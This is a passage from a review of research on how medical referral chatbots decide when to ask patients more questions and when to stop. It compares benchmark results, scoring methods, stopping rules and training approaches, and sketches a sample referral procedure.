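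| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 16.4% | 38.7% | 44.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.0% | 39.1% | 41.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | LawLLM-7B | 67.8% | 47.2% | −15.0 |
| Presacan and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 14.5% | 15.4 |
| Presacan and colleagues | Mistral-3.1-24B | 24.0% | 58.3% | 17.7 |
| Handler and colleagues (low-risk questions) | Average of five | 81% | 3.5% | about 16 |

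GPT-5.4 and Mistral make very different errors on the psychiatric notes because Mistral declines more often, but they are about equally good at telling sufficient notes from insufficient ones. Making GPT-5.4 more cautious could therefore produce results like Mistral's without improving its ability to detect missing information. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do much better on this measure, but they are newer models and were tested on a different task, in which the researchers had deliberately removed crucial facts. Those gaps may be easier to detect than the ones in real notes.

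The studies also use different definitions of sufficient information. For the legal cases, the standard was the facts in the court's judgment, and for the psychiatric notes, it was the opinion of psychiatrists who had read everything. In the test of health assistants, the language models that scored each conversation could see the patient's full story, which the assistant had to discover by asking. None of these definitions is directly based on whether a plausible answer would change what the patient should do.

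This matters most for coarse decisions. One HealthBench user described recurrent hand tremors but gave little context. Grok 3 first gave a detailed list of possible causes and some interim advice, and scored 0.08. With a more cautious prompt, it mentioned the causes briefly, recommended seeing a healthcare provider and explained when to seek emergency care, and scored 0.75. The score improved because the advice was broader and safe whatever the cause, and asking about the tremors might not have changed that advice. The 81% rate of premature closure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a referral chatbot would need to ask another question.

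A psychiatric note can also contain enough information to identify the broad group of disorders but not the exact diagnosis. Given the full notes, GPT-5.4 chose the exact diagnostic code 41% of the time and the right broad group 86% of the time. The first section of most of these notes would probably be enough to choose a hospital department, since the patients had all been admitted for psychiatric care.

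### Building the test for hospital referral

To test a referral chatbot, physicians need to label each case using the hospital's own list of departments. They should read the case one turn at a time, without seeing later answers, and mark the first turn at which no plausible answer to a further question would justify asking it. They should label urgency separately because a case may contain enough information to choose cardiology but not enough to decide whether the patient can wait.

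Even experts disagree about some cases. The two psychiatrists gave the same sufficiency label to 90.4% of the notes, but most notes were clearly sufficient, which makes high agreement easier to reach. On a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, they scored 0.59 out of 1. A tester can set the disputed cases aside and report them separately, since it would be unfair to call a model wrong where physicians disagree.

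Test cases with sufficient information to choose a department should still have some details missing. Zhang and colleagues compared consultations containing all the relevant facts with ones missing a crucial fact. A referral chatbot will usually face something in between, where many details are missing but none of them matters. A tester can create such cases by taking a full record and removing details that don't affect the choice of department, such as whether a sore throat is worse in the morning. Removing a detail that does affect it, such as a fever when the hospital has a fever clinic, produces the matching insufficient case. If the chatbot asks questions equally often in both cases, it is responding to missing details regardless of whether they affect the choice.

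Some replies contain both a decision and a question, for example "You should see ENT, but do you have a fever?" Presacan and colleagues counted a reply as asking if it gave a diagnosis and requested specific information, and as deciding if it gave a diagnosis with a vague remark about further evaluation. For a referral chatbot, recording whether the booking goes ahead before the patient replies may be more useful.

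In insufficient cases, the tester should also check what the model asks, because otherwise a model could pass the test by asking about anything. When Zhang and colleagues required Claude Opus 5 to ask a question, it still failed to ask a useful one within two rounds in 26% of the incomplete consultations. LegalOne-8B, another small legal model, was better than most of the open general-purpose models at noticing that facts were missing, but worse than most at asking for them.

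Finally, the test needs enough cases of each kind. About 94 of the psychiatric notes were insufficient, so GPT-5.4's 70.1% rate of premature diagnosis could easily be off by nine points in either direction. The published range of 68.3% to 71.9% is much narrower because it reflects only the variation between repeated runs on the same notes. A hospital that draws its test cases at random may find even fewer insufficient ones, so it should deliberately collect more before comparing models.

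## Finding why a model asks for too much detail

When testing shows that a referral chatbot over-questions, the builder needs to find out why, because a new prompt won't fix a fault that comes from somewhere else. Possible causes include the goal set in the prompt, the way developers score conversations, the lack of any penalty for asking, and differences in what models rate as worth knowing. Experiments show that prompts change how often models ask questions, but most of the other explanations are still conjecture for referral chatbots.

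### A complete history as the goal

A doctor diagnosing a headache wants to know when it began, how often it comes, how bad it is and what sets it off. A model whose goal is to complete a medical history has a reason to ask about each of these until it gets an answer, whether or not the answer could change which department the patient is sent to.

In *Collaborative Medical Triage under Uncertainty*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a referral system they built partly to avoid asking for unnecessary detail. They criticize language models for asking feverish patients their exact temperature or how long the fever has lasted, since neither answer helps much in choosing a department. They give no counts, so it's unclear how common the problem is.

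The system has three components, all using DeepSeek-V3. The first turns the patient's words into a standard history of the present illness. The second, the questioner, looks for gaps in that history and asks about them. The third recommends a department and, if the choice is very uncertain, gives the questioner a list of competing departments. The questioner then tries to tell these departments apart, for instance by asking whether a headache comes with projectile vomiting to help choose between neurology and neurosurgery. Otherwise, it goes back to asking about gaps in the history, such as the headache's frequency and triggers.

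The conversation lasts four rounds whatever the patient says. If the department is clear before then, the questioner has no candidates left to tell apart but must keep asking, and its only remaining goal is a fuller history. The system has written rules against "detail entanglement", such as asking how severe a pain is, but they don't let it stop early. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many questions came after the department was clear.

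In tests on 3,360 simulated patients, the system chose the right department 66.5% of the time in the first round and 74.2% in the fourth. This 7.7-point gain took three more questions per patient, or about 39 per extra correct referral, which is worthwhile at a penalty of 0.02 per question. But only 258 patients, or one in 13, went from a wrong referral to a right one. For nearly everyone else, the extra questions didn't change whether the referral was right, though some may still have been worth asking.

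Cheng and colleagues then used these 258 cases to test their written guidance. The full system scored 100%, but only because they had selected cases it eventually got right. The system scored 45.3% with no guidance and 62.0% with guidance for the questioner alone. This suggests the questioner's instructions matter, although the selection favours any version close to the full system. The guidance also covers which questions to ask first and which departments to rule out, so the result doesn't show how much the rules against detail contributed.

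A builder can test whether the goal in the prompt causes the extra questions by running the same cases under two prompts, with the same model and the same freedom to stop. One prompt should ask for a complete history and the other for a department from the hospital's list. If the second prompt leads to fewer questions in cases that already have enough detail to choose a department, and the referrals are just as accurate, the goal was at least part of the cause. In a system with several components, it also helps to record whether more than one department was still possible when the system asked each question.

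### Ordinary chat training favours answering

The evidence mostly suggests that the general training of chatbots does not cause over-questioning. If it did, models should ask too much even without a medical role. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 real and invented requests with varying amounts of information missing. They sorted its replies into types, including direct answers, hedged answers that cover many possibilities, "clarify" (up to three questions) and "interrogate" (more than three). GPT-4 asked questions more often when more information was missing, but direct answers were still by far the most common type.

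Herlihy and colleagues suggest that this comes from how developers train chatbots on human ratings. Raters often judge a single reply, so they never see the better answer a question could have led to, and an attempted answer looks more helpful. This is a conjecture, since they didn't compare a model before and after such training.

GPT-4 is an old model, but newer models also answered too readily under the basic prompt in the HealthBench experiment described earlier. In the legal study, however, most models over-questioned when the prompt told them to check for gaps.

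Li, Wu and Meng (2026) show in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* how much the prompt alone can change a model's behavior. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, questions about financial tables. Some questions were clear and others were ambiguous, for example because they didn't say which year's figure the user wanted.

| Prompt | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear | Answer score (out of 1) |
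|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Ask first, then answer | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Choose at each turn | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.48 |

Depending on the prompt, the same model never, always or sometimes asked a clarifying question. When it had a choice, it asked more often about clear questions than ambiguous ones, so the prompt changed how often it asked without teaching it when to ask. It also gave worse answers when it was forced to ask than when it wasn't allowed to. A larger or newer model might well choose better, and these results come from questions about financial tables, so they may not apply to medical ones.

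A builder can check whether the prompt is at fault by sending the model the same opening messages with and without the hospital's prompt, then sorting the first replies using Herlihy and colleagues' categories. If the model mostly answers without the prompt but asks questions when the prompt is included, the builder should rewrite the prompt before trying anything more expensive. If it asks for detail either way, the cause is more likely to be in the model itself.

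### Scores that reward coverage

If developers choose a model, tune a prompt or train a system using a score that rewards each fact collected, the resulting chatbot will tend to ask more questions. There is some evidence that such scores favour longer interviews, but much less evidence that they have made any particular chatbot over-question.

Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues (2026), in *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation*, tested 18 models on ten invented cases of stroke and related conditions. A neurosurgeon played the patient and scored the conversations, awarding up to 50 points for taking the history and 50 for the tests and treatment that followed. In the eight non-emergency cases, models that asked more questions tended to get higher history scores (correlation 0.65).

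With only 16 models in that calculation, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The correlation also doesn't show that the extra questions were unnecessary. A suspected stroke needs a careful history, and Masuda and colleagues thought that models asking few questions, notably Gemini 3.1 Pro, had decided too soon. The prompt also told every model to ask about the patient's past illnesses, medicines, allergies, and smoking and drinking habits.

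More questions didn't guarantee a good score, though. Kimi K2.6 averaged 16.5 questions and earned 52.5% of the history points, while Qwen3-Max averaged 20 and earned 61.0%. Across all ten cases, Qwen3-Max had the third-lowest score of the 18 models for tests and treatment, and it made two potentially life-threatening mistakes. A builder who looked only at how much history the model collected would have missed these problems.

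Masuda and colleagues limited each history to 20 questions because models that ask or write more can score higher on tests. The limit reduces that advantage but doesn't remove it, because a model can still gain points by asking 20 questions when eight would be enough.

Scoring for referral systems can also reward coverage. Cheng and colleagues had a language model rate their system's questioning from 1 to 5. Covering the main symptoms earned a 3, while a 5 required "comprehensive systematic collection", with follow-up on the characteristics and duration of pain. A builder who tuned the system to this rating could undo the rule against asking how severe a pain is.

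*When and What to Ask* (2026) takes a similar approach for training as well as testing. It removes details from a complete question and checks whether the model asks for them. In one example, about a boy with a swollen abdomen, the removed details include his exact age, vital signs, gestational age at birth and detailed diet. These may matter for the original exam question. For referral, the boy would probably go to paediatrics whatever his gestational age, though his vital signs could show that he needs emergency care. Using the same list for a referral chatbot would therefore reward several unnecessary questions.

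HealthBench is a less likely cause. It scores one reply, so a model can't raise its score by prolonging an interview. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes one part of it as testing whether a model notices missing clinical details and asks for them. Another part covers emergencies and treats both missed and needless escalation as errors, but the description includes no similar penalty for needless questions.

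A scoring method can reward a model for asking questions without rewarding every question. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) has evaluators separate essential questions from useful but non-essential ones before scoring. A model that misses an essential question can't make up for it by asking others, and the rubric also favors avoiding unnecessary questions. The model gets credit for a question even if the patient can't answer it, which is fairer than counting the facts it obtained. For referral, an essential question would have to be one where a plausible answer could change the department or the urgency.

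A builder can check whether their own tests favour over-questioning by using saved conversations that ended in the right department. They can remove the questions that had no bearing on the choice, along with their answers, and score the conversations again. If the score falls, the test rewards detail that the decision didn't need. This check doesn't show how a company trained its model.

### No penalty for another question

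A score that counts only correct decisions can still encourage over-questioning. If the score has no penalty for extra questions, a model that handles the answers correctly can use every available turn without lowering its score.

The prompt in the stroke benchmark told models not to ask unnecessary questions, but the benchmark's general list of deductions includes no penalty for them within the 20-question limit. Models lost five points for ordering a clearly low-value test or for trying to continue after question 20. Qwen3-Max averaged 20 questions, so it used its full allowance in essentially every non-emergency case. It may have treated the limit as a target, or it may have been bad at judging when to stop.

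Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, include a penalty in their benchmark, which covers general-knowledge questions and product recommendations. They calculate each conversation's score as:

score = 1 if the model identifies what the user meant (otherwise 0) − cost of the model's words − penalties

The penalties cover faults such as asking again after the user's meaning is clear or failing to commit before the conversation reaches its limit. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how efficiently they asked questions and when they stopped. These differences are a good reason to include a penalty when comparing models, but they don't show that the lack of one caused the extra questions.

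Ta and colleagues base the penalty on the length of the model's text, which is a poor guide to the burden on patients. "Please list all your medicines" is a short request that could take several minutes to answer. A hospital would do better to base the penalty on the patient's time.

The simplest check is to change the limit on questions. If a model asks about 10 questions when it may ask 10, and 20 when it may ask 20, with no improvement in its referrals, it is probably asking as many as the limit allows, whether or not they help. The builder can then keep the limit fixed and state in the prompt how much of the patient's time each question takes, for example about 25 seconds. The model should drop questions that are unlikely to change the referral and keep the ones about red flags. If it drops both kinds equally, the prompt has reduced the number of questions without improving how the model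 selects them.

*LHAW* provides a rule that could be used to check test logs for over-questioning. It marks a conversation as inefficient if the model asked at least three questions and the improvement was small for the number asked, meaning below 0.3 on the paper's efficiency scale. A hospital would need to set its own cut-off, and one important answer about a red flag should outweigh a poor average.

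### Differences in what models rate as worth knowing

Two models may ask different questions even with the same prompt, scoring and limit. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) studied this by separating the choice of what to learn from the wording of the question. They showed 11 open models short arguments on controversial topics, such as school uniforms, and asked whether each was worth pursuing for a given purpose. A model's rating was the probability it gave to "Yes". The models agreed only partly, with a correlation between two models' ratings that was usually between 0.2 and 0.6 over 10,082 combinations of argument and purpose.

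De Lima and Yang then simulated interviews of 100 steps. At each step, a model rated seven views that the interviewee might hold, four on the current topic and three on other topics, and a program selected the one with the highest rating. The interviews changed topic at 56% of steps with Qwen2.5-14B's ratings and at 29.5% with Phi-4-mini's. They stayed on a topic for an average of 1.8 steps with Qwen2.5-14B and 3.4 with Phi-4-mini, compared with 2.3 when the program selected views at random.

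In a medical conversation, ratings like Phi-4-mini's could lead a chatbot to ask several questions in a row about the same cough. This is speculation, because the study involved no patients and no decision depended on the answers. The models didn't write questions, and the simulated interviewee confirmed each view at random. Staying on one topic isn't necessarily over-questioning, since the fourth question about chest pain may be the one that changes the decision.

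These ratings also depended on the prompt. De Lima and Yang tested views very similar to ones the interviewee had already confirmed. Qwen2.5-14B gave them an average rating of 0.26 when the prompt said that repeated information was less valuable, and 0.89 without that instruction, even though it had the earlier answers in its input. The instruction made little difference to the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which still gave them 0.96. If a model keeps asking about points already covered, an explicit instruction is therefore worth trying before replacing the model, though it may not work on a small one.

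A builder can test whether the choice of model matters by swapping in another one and keeping everything else the same. For a more precise check, the builder can give each model a fixed list of questions and ask it to rank them by how much they help in choosing a department. In the earlier sore throat example, breathlessness should rank above losing one's voice, which helps only with the diagnosis. A model that reverses them is probably ranking questions by how much they help with the diagnosis. The builder should repeat the check with different wording, because changing "Yes" to "Valuable" noticeably altered one model's rankings in De Lima and Yang's study.

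### What studies of people can suggest

People also seek information that can't change what they do, like the scan that many subjects wanted in the experiment by Baron and colleagues. In another experiment, Bastardi and Shafir asked 122 students to imagine a mortgage applicant with an unpaid debt of $5,000, and 71% rejected the application. Another 111 students learned only that the debt was either $5,000 or $25,000. Most people would reject the applicant in either case, but 75% of this group chose to wait for the correct figure. The figure should have made little difference, but waiting for it changed many decisions. After those who waited learned that the debt was $5,000, only 44% of the whole group rejected the application.

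Experienced clinicians can show the same effect. *The beguiling pursuit of more information*, by Redelmeier, Shafir and Aujla, reports a randomised survey of 1,206 clinicians. Some received all the facts at the start, while others received one of them only later. The kidney donation result mentioned earlier came from 171 dialysis nurses. The study found similar differences among 461 urologists considering surgery for prostate cancer and 574 academic physicians considering emergency care for chest pain. It shows that seeking a fact can change how much weight a clinician gives it, but it does not show how often clinicians ask for too much.

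People's reasons for gathering too much information may not apply to language models. Bastardi and Shafir suggest that gathering more information can make someone feel and appear more responsible when deciding another person's fate. *Why clinicians overtest*, a review, reports that clinicians who have recently made a serious mistake tend to order more tests. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh has no memory of earlier mistakes. It could have learned the habit of asking from written consultations, but none of these studies tests that. The review also attributes overtesting to doctors neglecting how common a disease is, which leads them to read too much into a positive result. A model with the same fault might keep asking about unlikely conditions after every "yes". A builder can check for this by comparing the model's probabilities with the hospital's records.

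A builder can adapt the clinician survey to test whether asking for a fact changes a model's decision. The builder first collects conversations in which the model asked a question, received an answer and chose a department. For each case, the builder then starts a new conversation, puts the same answer in the patient's opening message and has the model choose again without asking anything. If the department changes more often than when the builder reruns the original conversation, the model may be giving extra weight to facts it asked for. The order of the facts also differs between the two versions, so the builder should try the added fact in more than one place in the opening message.

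## Limiting questions with instructions and stopping rules

A builder can often reduce over-questioning without retraining the model. The simplest change is to rewrite the prompt. The builder can also have the chatbot skip questions whose answers are already known, limit the number of questions it asks, stop once the model's confidence is high enough, or calculate which question to ask next. Any of these changes can make the chatbot decide too soon, so after each one the builder should repeat the test, using both cases that contain enough information to decide and cases that don't.

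### Naming the decision and its options

The prompt for a referral chatbot should define the decision as choosing a department and an urgency level. It should list the hospital's departments and tell the model to ask only questions whose answers could change that decision.

Huang and colleagues used a similar prompt for their medical cases. They listed the possible recommendations and the topics the model could ask about, warned it that some topics were irrelevant, and told it to skip any that couldn't help it choose between the recommendations. In cases with one missing fact, GPT-5 asked an average of 2.5 questions when the list had no unrelated topics and 2.8 after the researchers added some. The average for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, rose from 3.1 to 5.3. GPT-5 mostly avoided the unrelated topics, but it still asked more than twice as many questions as the cases required.

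A general instruction to ask few questions can leave one model asking too many and another stopping too soon. In the same study's logic puzzles, every model's prompt included an instruction to reach the answer with as few questions as possible. When a puzzle required one missing fact, GPT-5 asked 2.1 questions on average and always got enough information to solve it, while Gemini 3 Flash asked 1.3 and got enough 94.5% of the time. When a puzzle required three facts, GPT-5 asked 4.7 questions and got enough information in 95.5% of cases, while Gemini asked 2.8 and got enough in only 40.5%.

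Huang and colleagues also removed the advice on choosing questions from the puzzle prompt. Three of the four models then gathered enough information 4 to 11 points less often, but the fourth improved by 8 points. Adding similar advice to a set of gene-network problems slightly hurt two of the models and made no clear difference to the others. An instruction that works with one model may therefore not work with its replacement.

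Giving the model the decision rules helped much more. When GPT-5-mini had the clinical decision trees for the cases, its accuracy on cases with three missing facts rose from 55.7% to 88.4%. It asked about all three facts in 70% of these cases, up from 33%. The researchers had built the cases from the exact wording of these trees, so a hospital should expect a smaller gain. Still, the rules that guidance nurses use to choose a department are probably worth adding to the prompt.

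A longer prompt can also make over-questioning worse if it asks for the wrong things. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, 2026) compared two prompts using 66 primary care cases, with six people playing the patients. The detailed prompt told Qwen3-14B to work through the main symptom, related symptoms, past illnesses, family history, smoking and alcohol. The minimal prompt told it to interview the patient one question at a time and end when appropriate. The study tested each prompt with the model's step-by-step reasoning on and off, and physicians checked how much of each case's history the chatbot asked about.

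| Prompt | Reasoning | Whole history covered | Family history covered | Interviews with a repeated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | On | 72.3% | 98.2% | 6.1% |
| Detailed | Off | 59.8% | 7.1% | 10.6% |
| Minimal | On | 60.5% | 58.9% | 4.5% |
| Minimal | Off | 54.0% | 21.4% | 15.2% |

The combination with the best coverage would be a poor choice for referral, where a question about family history rarely changes which department the patient is sent to. Thawinwisan didn't analyse conversation length and notes that higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean greater efficiency.

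The model covered family history less often with the detailed prompt without reasoning than with the minimal prompt. Thawinwisan suggests that the model tended to stay on topics that came early in the prompt. A program also ended every interview after 15 turns, a limit the model hadn't been told about, so it may never have reached topics near the end of the prompt. A referral prompt should therefore put the red-flag questions first.

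### Skipping questions with known answers

Before the chatbot asks a question, a program can check whether the patient's record or an earlier message already contains the answer. The Guangzhou symptom app described earlier did a simple version of this by sending patients with a confirmed disease directly to a department. Records go out of date, so the chatbot may still need to confirm an old answer if a change would affect the decision.

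An earlier reply can also make a whole group of questions irrelevant. A patient who has no pain doesn't need to say where it is or how bad it is. This works only if the chatbot asks the broad question first. In the medical cases with three missing facts, GPT-5-mini chose the right recommendation 82% of the time when it asked about all three in the order of the decision tree, and 62% when it asked in a different order. It may have been less likely to follow the order in harder cases, so the order may not explain the whole difference.

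### Setting a maximum or minimum number of questions

A limit on conversation length is easy to add, but it affects only conversations that would otherwise exceed it. Huang and colleagues found that raising the limit from 10 turns to 20 did not significantly change how often models learned enough to solve the logic puzzles. They left the limit out of the standard prompt because stating it can change when a model stops. A model may also use its full allowance whether or not it needs to, as happened in the stroke benchmark.

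Packing several questions into each message can keep a model under a turn limit, but it can also reduce what the model learns. With the same total number of questions, models often learned more in the logic and gene problems when they spread the questions over more turns. A model that asks everything at once can't use one answer to choose the next question. The arithmetic problems were an exception, because some models that had to ask one question at a time stopped early and guessed.

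Requiring a minimum number of questions addresses premature closure. In puzzles with three missing facts, Huang and colleagues rejected any answer the model gave before its third question and told it to ask another. After three questions, it could stop asking at any point.

| Model | Learned enough, no minimum | Learned enough, minimum of three | Extra questions on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 65.7% | 0.5 |
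| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% | 53.2% | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.8% | 82.5% | 0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 88.7% | 0.1 |

Only the two Qwen models improved significantly. They asked between four and five extra questions for each additional puzzle in which they got enough information, which would be worthwhile if the same held for referrals. But the researchers knew how many facts were missing from each puzzle, and a hospital doesn't know this about its patients. A minimum of three questions would make someone with an obvious dental problem answer two or three unnecessary ones. A hospital could instead require a question only for complaints that the model referred too quickly in the hospital's own tests.

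### Stopping when the model is confident

A confidence rule lets the number of questions vary from patient to patient. In *MEDIQ*, Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of this rule with older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3. The models started with a patient's age, sex and main complaint, and had to answer a multiple-choice medical question. When the prompt let them either ask the patient something or answer, they usually asked nothing, and their accuracy was 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they had to answer immediately.

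Repeated and unanswerable questions caused part of the problem by cluttering the conversation. With GPT-3.5, removing the repeats and rewriting the dialogue as a paragraph raised accuracy by 5.7 points, which put it 2.3 points above the accuracy of answering immediately. A developer can do something similar by having the chatbot keep a short summary of the facts and choose the department from that instead of the full transcript.

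The best stopping rule had the model explain what it was unsure about and rate its confidence on a five-point scale. A program averaged three ratings, and the model could answer only if the average met a cut-off. Accuracy was 22.3% higher in relative terms than when the prompt simply allowed questions, and 12.1% higher than when the model answered immediately. The rule closed about half the accuracy gap between starting with almost no information and having the full record. The researchers tried several cut-offs and reported the best, so the reported gain is probably somewhat too high.

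The explanations mattered more for choosing questions than for deciding when to stop. In one example, the model noted that the patient hadn't mentioned any history of liver disease, then asked about yellowing skin and dark urine. The answers would fill a gap in the record but might not affect the decision. A referral prompt should instead have the model explain which departments are still possible and what answer would change its choice.

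Newer models still differ greatly in how readily they ask for more information before deciding. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) showed three models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence on each of 50 invented patients. The models weren't told how much was missing, and could give a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of evidence, or defer to a clinician. Even with all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in 50% of cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

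Those questions couldn't have produced anything new, because the case records were exhausted. This doesn't show that Qwen had enough evidence for a diagnosis, since the data don't label when a model should decide, ask or defer. But if a model asks for more information in half the complete cases, a builder shouldn't rely on it to decide when to stop.

Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen's questions were better than random ones. In 105 cases where Qwen asked for more information and some was still unrevealed, they compared the item it chose with one drawn at random.

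| After the extra item | Qwen's choice | Random item |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Gave a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Correct, out of the diagnoses it gave | 64.8% | 66.7% |

The difference in how often Qwen gave a diagnosis is of borderline statistical significance, and chance could easily explain the difference in correct diagnoses. If asking its own questions mainly made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis, a confidence rule could end the conversation without improving the diagnosis.

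Deferring also has drawbacks. Compared with a version that could only diagnose or decline, the version that could also ask avoided 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of 105 correct ones. It also made some new mistakes, so the overall rate of wrong diagnoses barely changed. Deferring would be more attractive for referral, where a nurse might resolve the question in two minutes.

A system can also score how complete the information is instead of relying on the model's confidence. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for traditional Chinese medicine that scores each turn by the kinds of evidence collected so far, such as main symptoms, tongue signs and pulse. If the score is too low, it asks about what is missing. To prevent endless questioning, it cuts off repeated replies that contain only questions, and it stops when the patient asks it to.

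The cut-off is a useful safeguard, but its effect is unknown. The main benchmark gave the system complete case descriptions, so the questioning part never ran. The completeness score would also be a poor guide for referral, because it depends on how many categories are filled, whether or not they matter to the choice of department. For example, a patient with a sore throat would have to describe their tongue before the system moved on.

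### Choosing the question with the most information

Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, choose each question by calculation. At every turn, their system goes through four steps:

1. The model lists five specific diagnoses and gives each a confidence score from 0.1 to 1.
2. It writes five possible questions. Four of them each test the leading diagnosis against one of the others, and the fifth looks for a disease that isn't on the list.
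3. For each question, the model imagines that the patient says yes, then that the patient says no, and makes a new list of diagnoses each time. A program uses these lists to score the question.
4. The system asks the question with the highest score and uses the reply to update the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It also smooths them slightly to keep the leading diagnosis from becoming too dominant.

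The score has three parts:

score = 0.5 × information gain + 0.35 × difference + 0.15 × spread

The difference is large if yes and no answers would lead to unrelated areas of medicine. The spread is large if the new lists still give several diagnoses similar weight, which makes the system more likely to keep exploring. The system stops after 10 turns, or earlier if the top diagnosis exceeds 97% or leads the second by more than 85 points.

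Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify on 469 cases, each starting with only basic personal details and the main symptom. With Llama 3.3 70B, MedClarify averaged 8.96 questions, compared with 9.81 for the same model asking ordinary follow-up questions, and its accuracy was 5.7 points higher. The gain was smaller with the newer GPT-5.1, whose accuracy on one set of 129 cases rose from 48.1% to 50.4%, or about three more patients diagnosed correctly. MedClarify's main benefit was better diagnosis, since it saved less than one question per patient and both versions came close to the limit of 10 questions.

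One of the published examples shows why this method can still over-question. A 50-year-old man reported an hour of severe lower chest pain. After 10 ordinary questions, the model wrongly diagnosed a heart problem, while MedClarify's 10 questions led to the correct diagnosis, acute pancreatitis. But the man needed emergency care either way, so his opening message was enough for triage. At PreA's pace, the 10 questions would have delayed him by almost four minutes.

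The cause is the information gain problem described earlier, since MedClarify's prompt requires specific diseases instead of departments. The difference term doesn't solve this because it compares chapters of the International Classification of Diseases, which don't match hospital departments. Tonsillitis and pneumonia are in the same chapter, but patients with them would usually go to different departments.

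MedClarify's scoring can also undervalue red-flag questions, because it calculates information gain as though yes and no were equally likely. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-hundred emergency, only about 11% of patients would say yes to the imperfect red-flag question. A yes raises the chance of an emergency from 1% to 7.5%, which makes the outcome less certain. Giving that answer a weight of one half instead of 11% changes the question's information gain from 0.019 bits to −0.12 bits. The other two terms might offset this, but whether the chatbot asks a question that could save a life shouldn't depend on them. The emergency might also be missing from the list, since the model names only five diagnoses and can't give any of them a score below 0.1.

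A builder could adapt the method by replacing the diagnoses with departments and urgency levels, weighting each answer by its probability, and scoring questions by decision value. The result would be close to the method Dong and colleagues tested. Simulating the answers to five questions takes 10 extra model calls per turn, so the builder may also want to check that the calculation doesn't keep patients waiting.

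### A sample stopping procedure for referral

The procedure below combines the more promising of these ideas. Clinicians first write a short list of red flags for each common complaint. A program makes sure the chatbot asks about them, so this step doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

1. Read the patient's opening message and record. If the message already describes an emergency, direct the patient to emergency care, alert staff and ask nothing else.
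2. Ask about the red flags for this complaint, even if the department is obvious. Show them together in one message so that the patient can tick any that apply. If the patient ticks one, direct them to the urgent care that clinicians have specified for it. If the reply is unclear, ask about each sign separately.
3. Have the model choose the plausible departments from the hospital's list and give each a probability. If all the alternatives to the leading department add up to less than 2%, refer the patient.
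4. Otherwise, have the model suggest up to three questions. For each one, it must name an answer that would change the department and estimate how often patients from each department would give that answer. Discard any question that the record or an earlier reply has already answered, or whose decision value is lower than the penalty for asking it.
5. If any questions are left, ask the one with the highest net value, add the reply to the summary and go back to step 3. If the reply mentions a new symptom, go back to step 2 instead.
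6. If no questions are left, refer the patient to the leading department. If the patient wants to stop, or the chatbot has asked five questions about the department and is still unsure, send the summary to a nurse.

The 2% figure comes from the invented penalties used earlier, and the limit of five is a guess. A hospital should replace both with figures from its own tests. The whole procedure is untested, and steps 3 and 4 will work badly if the model's probabilities are wrong. An overconfident model could still choose the wrong department, but it couldn't skip the red flags.

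For the patient with the sore throat and cough, the chatbot would first ask about signs such as struggling to breathe or being unable to swallow saliva. Suppose the patient has none of these, and the estimated chance of a respiratory problem is still 30%. Questions about duration and voice loss have no decision value, so the chatbot asks about milder breathlessness. If the patient says no, the chance falls to 9%, which is too low for another question of the same strength to be worthwhile, so the chatbot refers the patient to ENT after two questions.

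The chatbot would need to ask the patient with chest tightness only one question. That question would cover the red flags for the complaint, including whether the attacks are becoming more frequent, which the doctor model in the original dialogue never established.

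## Training a model to ask only what the decision needs

The stopping procedure above calculates the value of each question while the patient waits. Training can do some of this work in advance. A builder can train the model to imitate good conversations, show it the best question to ask at each point, or let it question simulated patients and reward it for the outcome. All three methods require a model that the builder can modify, and the studies below trained small models, with at most 14 billion parameters.

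### Imitating good conversations

*PIORS*, the reception-nurse system from 2024, is an early example of training for hospital referral. Its nurse recommends a department, then collects symptoms and medical history for the doctor. It should ask questions before the recommendation only if the patient's description is too vague. This order separates questions that might change the recommendation from questions that only help the doctor, and a patient who leaves before the history is complete still knows where to go.

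The developers created the training conversations from 2,400 outpatient records covering 36 departments. GPT-4o played both the nurse and the patient. At each turn, the simulated nurse chose one of seven actions, such as asking about symptoms or recommending a department, and then wrote a reply. A supervisor, also a language model, advised the nurse when the patient seemed annoyed, the conversation became repetitive or information was missing. The developers then trained Qwen2-7B on these conversations.

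To find out what this workflow contributed, they trained a second nurse model on conversations that GPT-4o produced without the list of actions or the supervisor. They tested the models on simulated patients from 500 other records.

| Nurse model | Right department | Turns | Characters per turn | History collected (score out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B before training | 63.4% | 4.22 | 336 | 2.28 |
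| Trained without the workflow | 78.6% | 3.37 | 203 | 2.20 |
| Trained with the workflow | 82.2% | 3.22 | 140 | 3.01 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from training on simulated conversations of either kind. The workflow added 3.6 points, or 18 patients out of 500, which could be due to chance. Its benefit was clearer in the conversations, which were about a third shorter overall and still collected more of the history.

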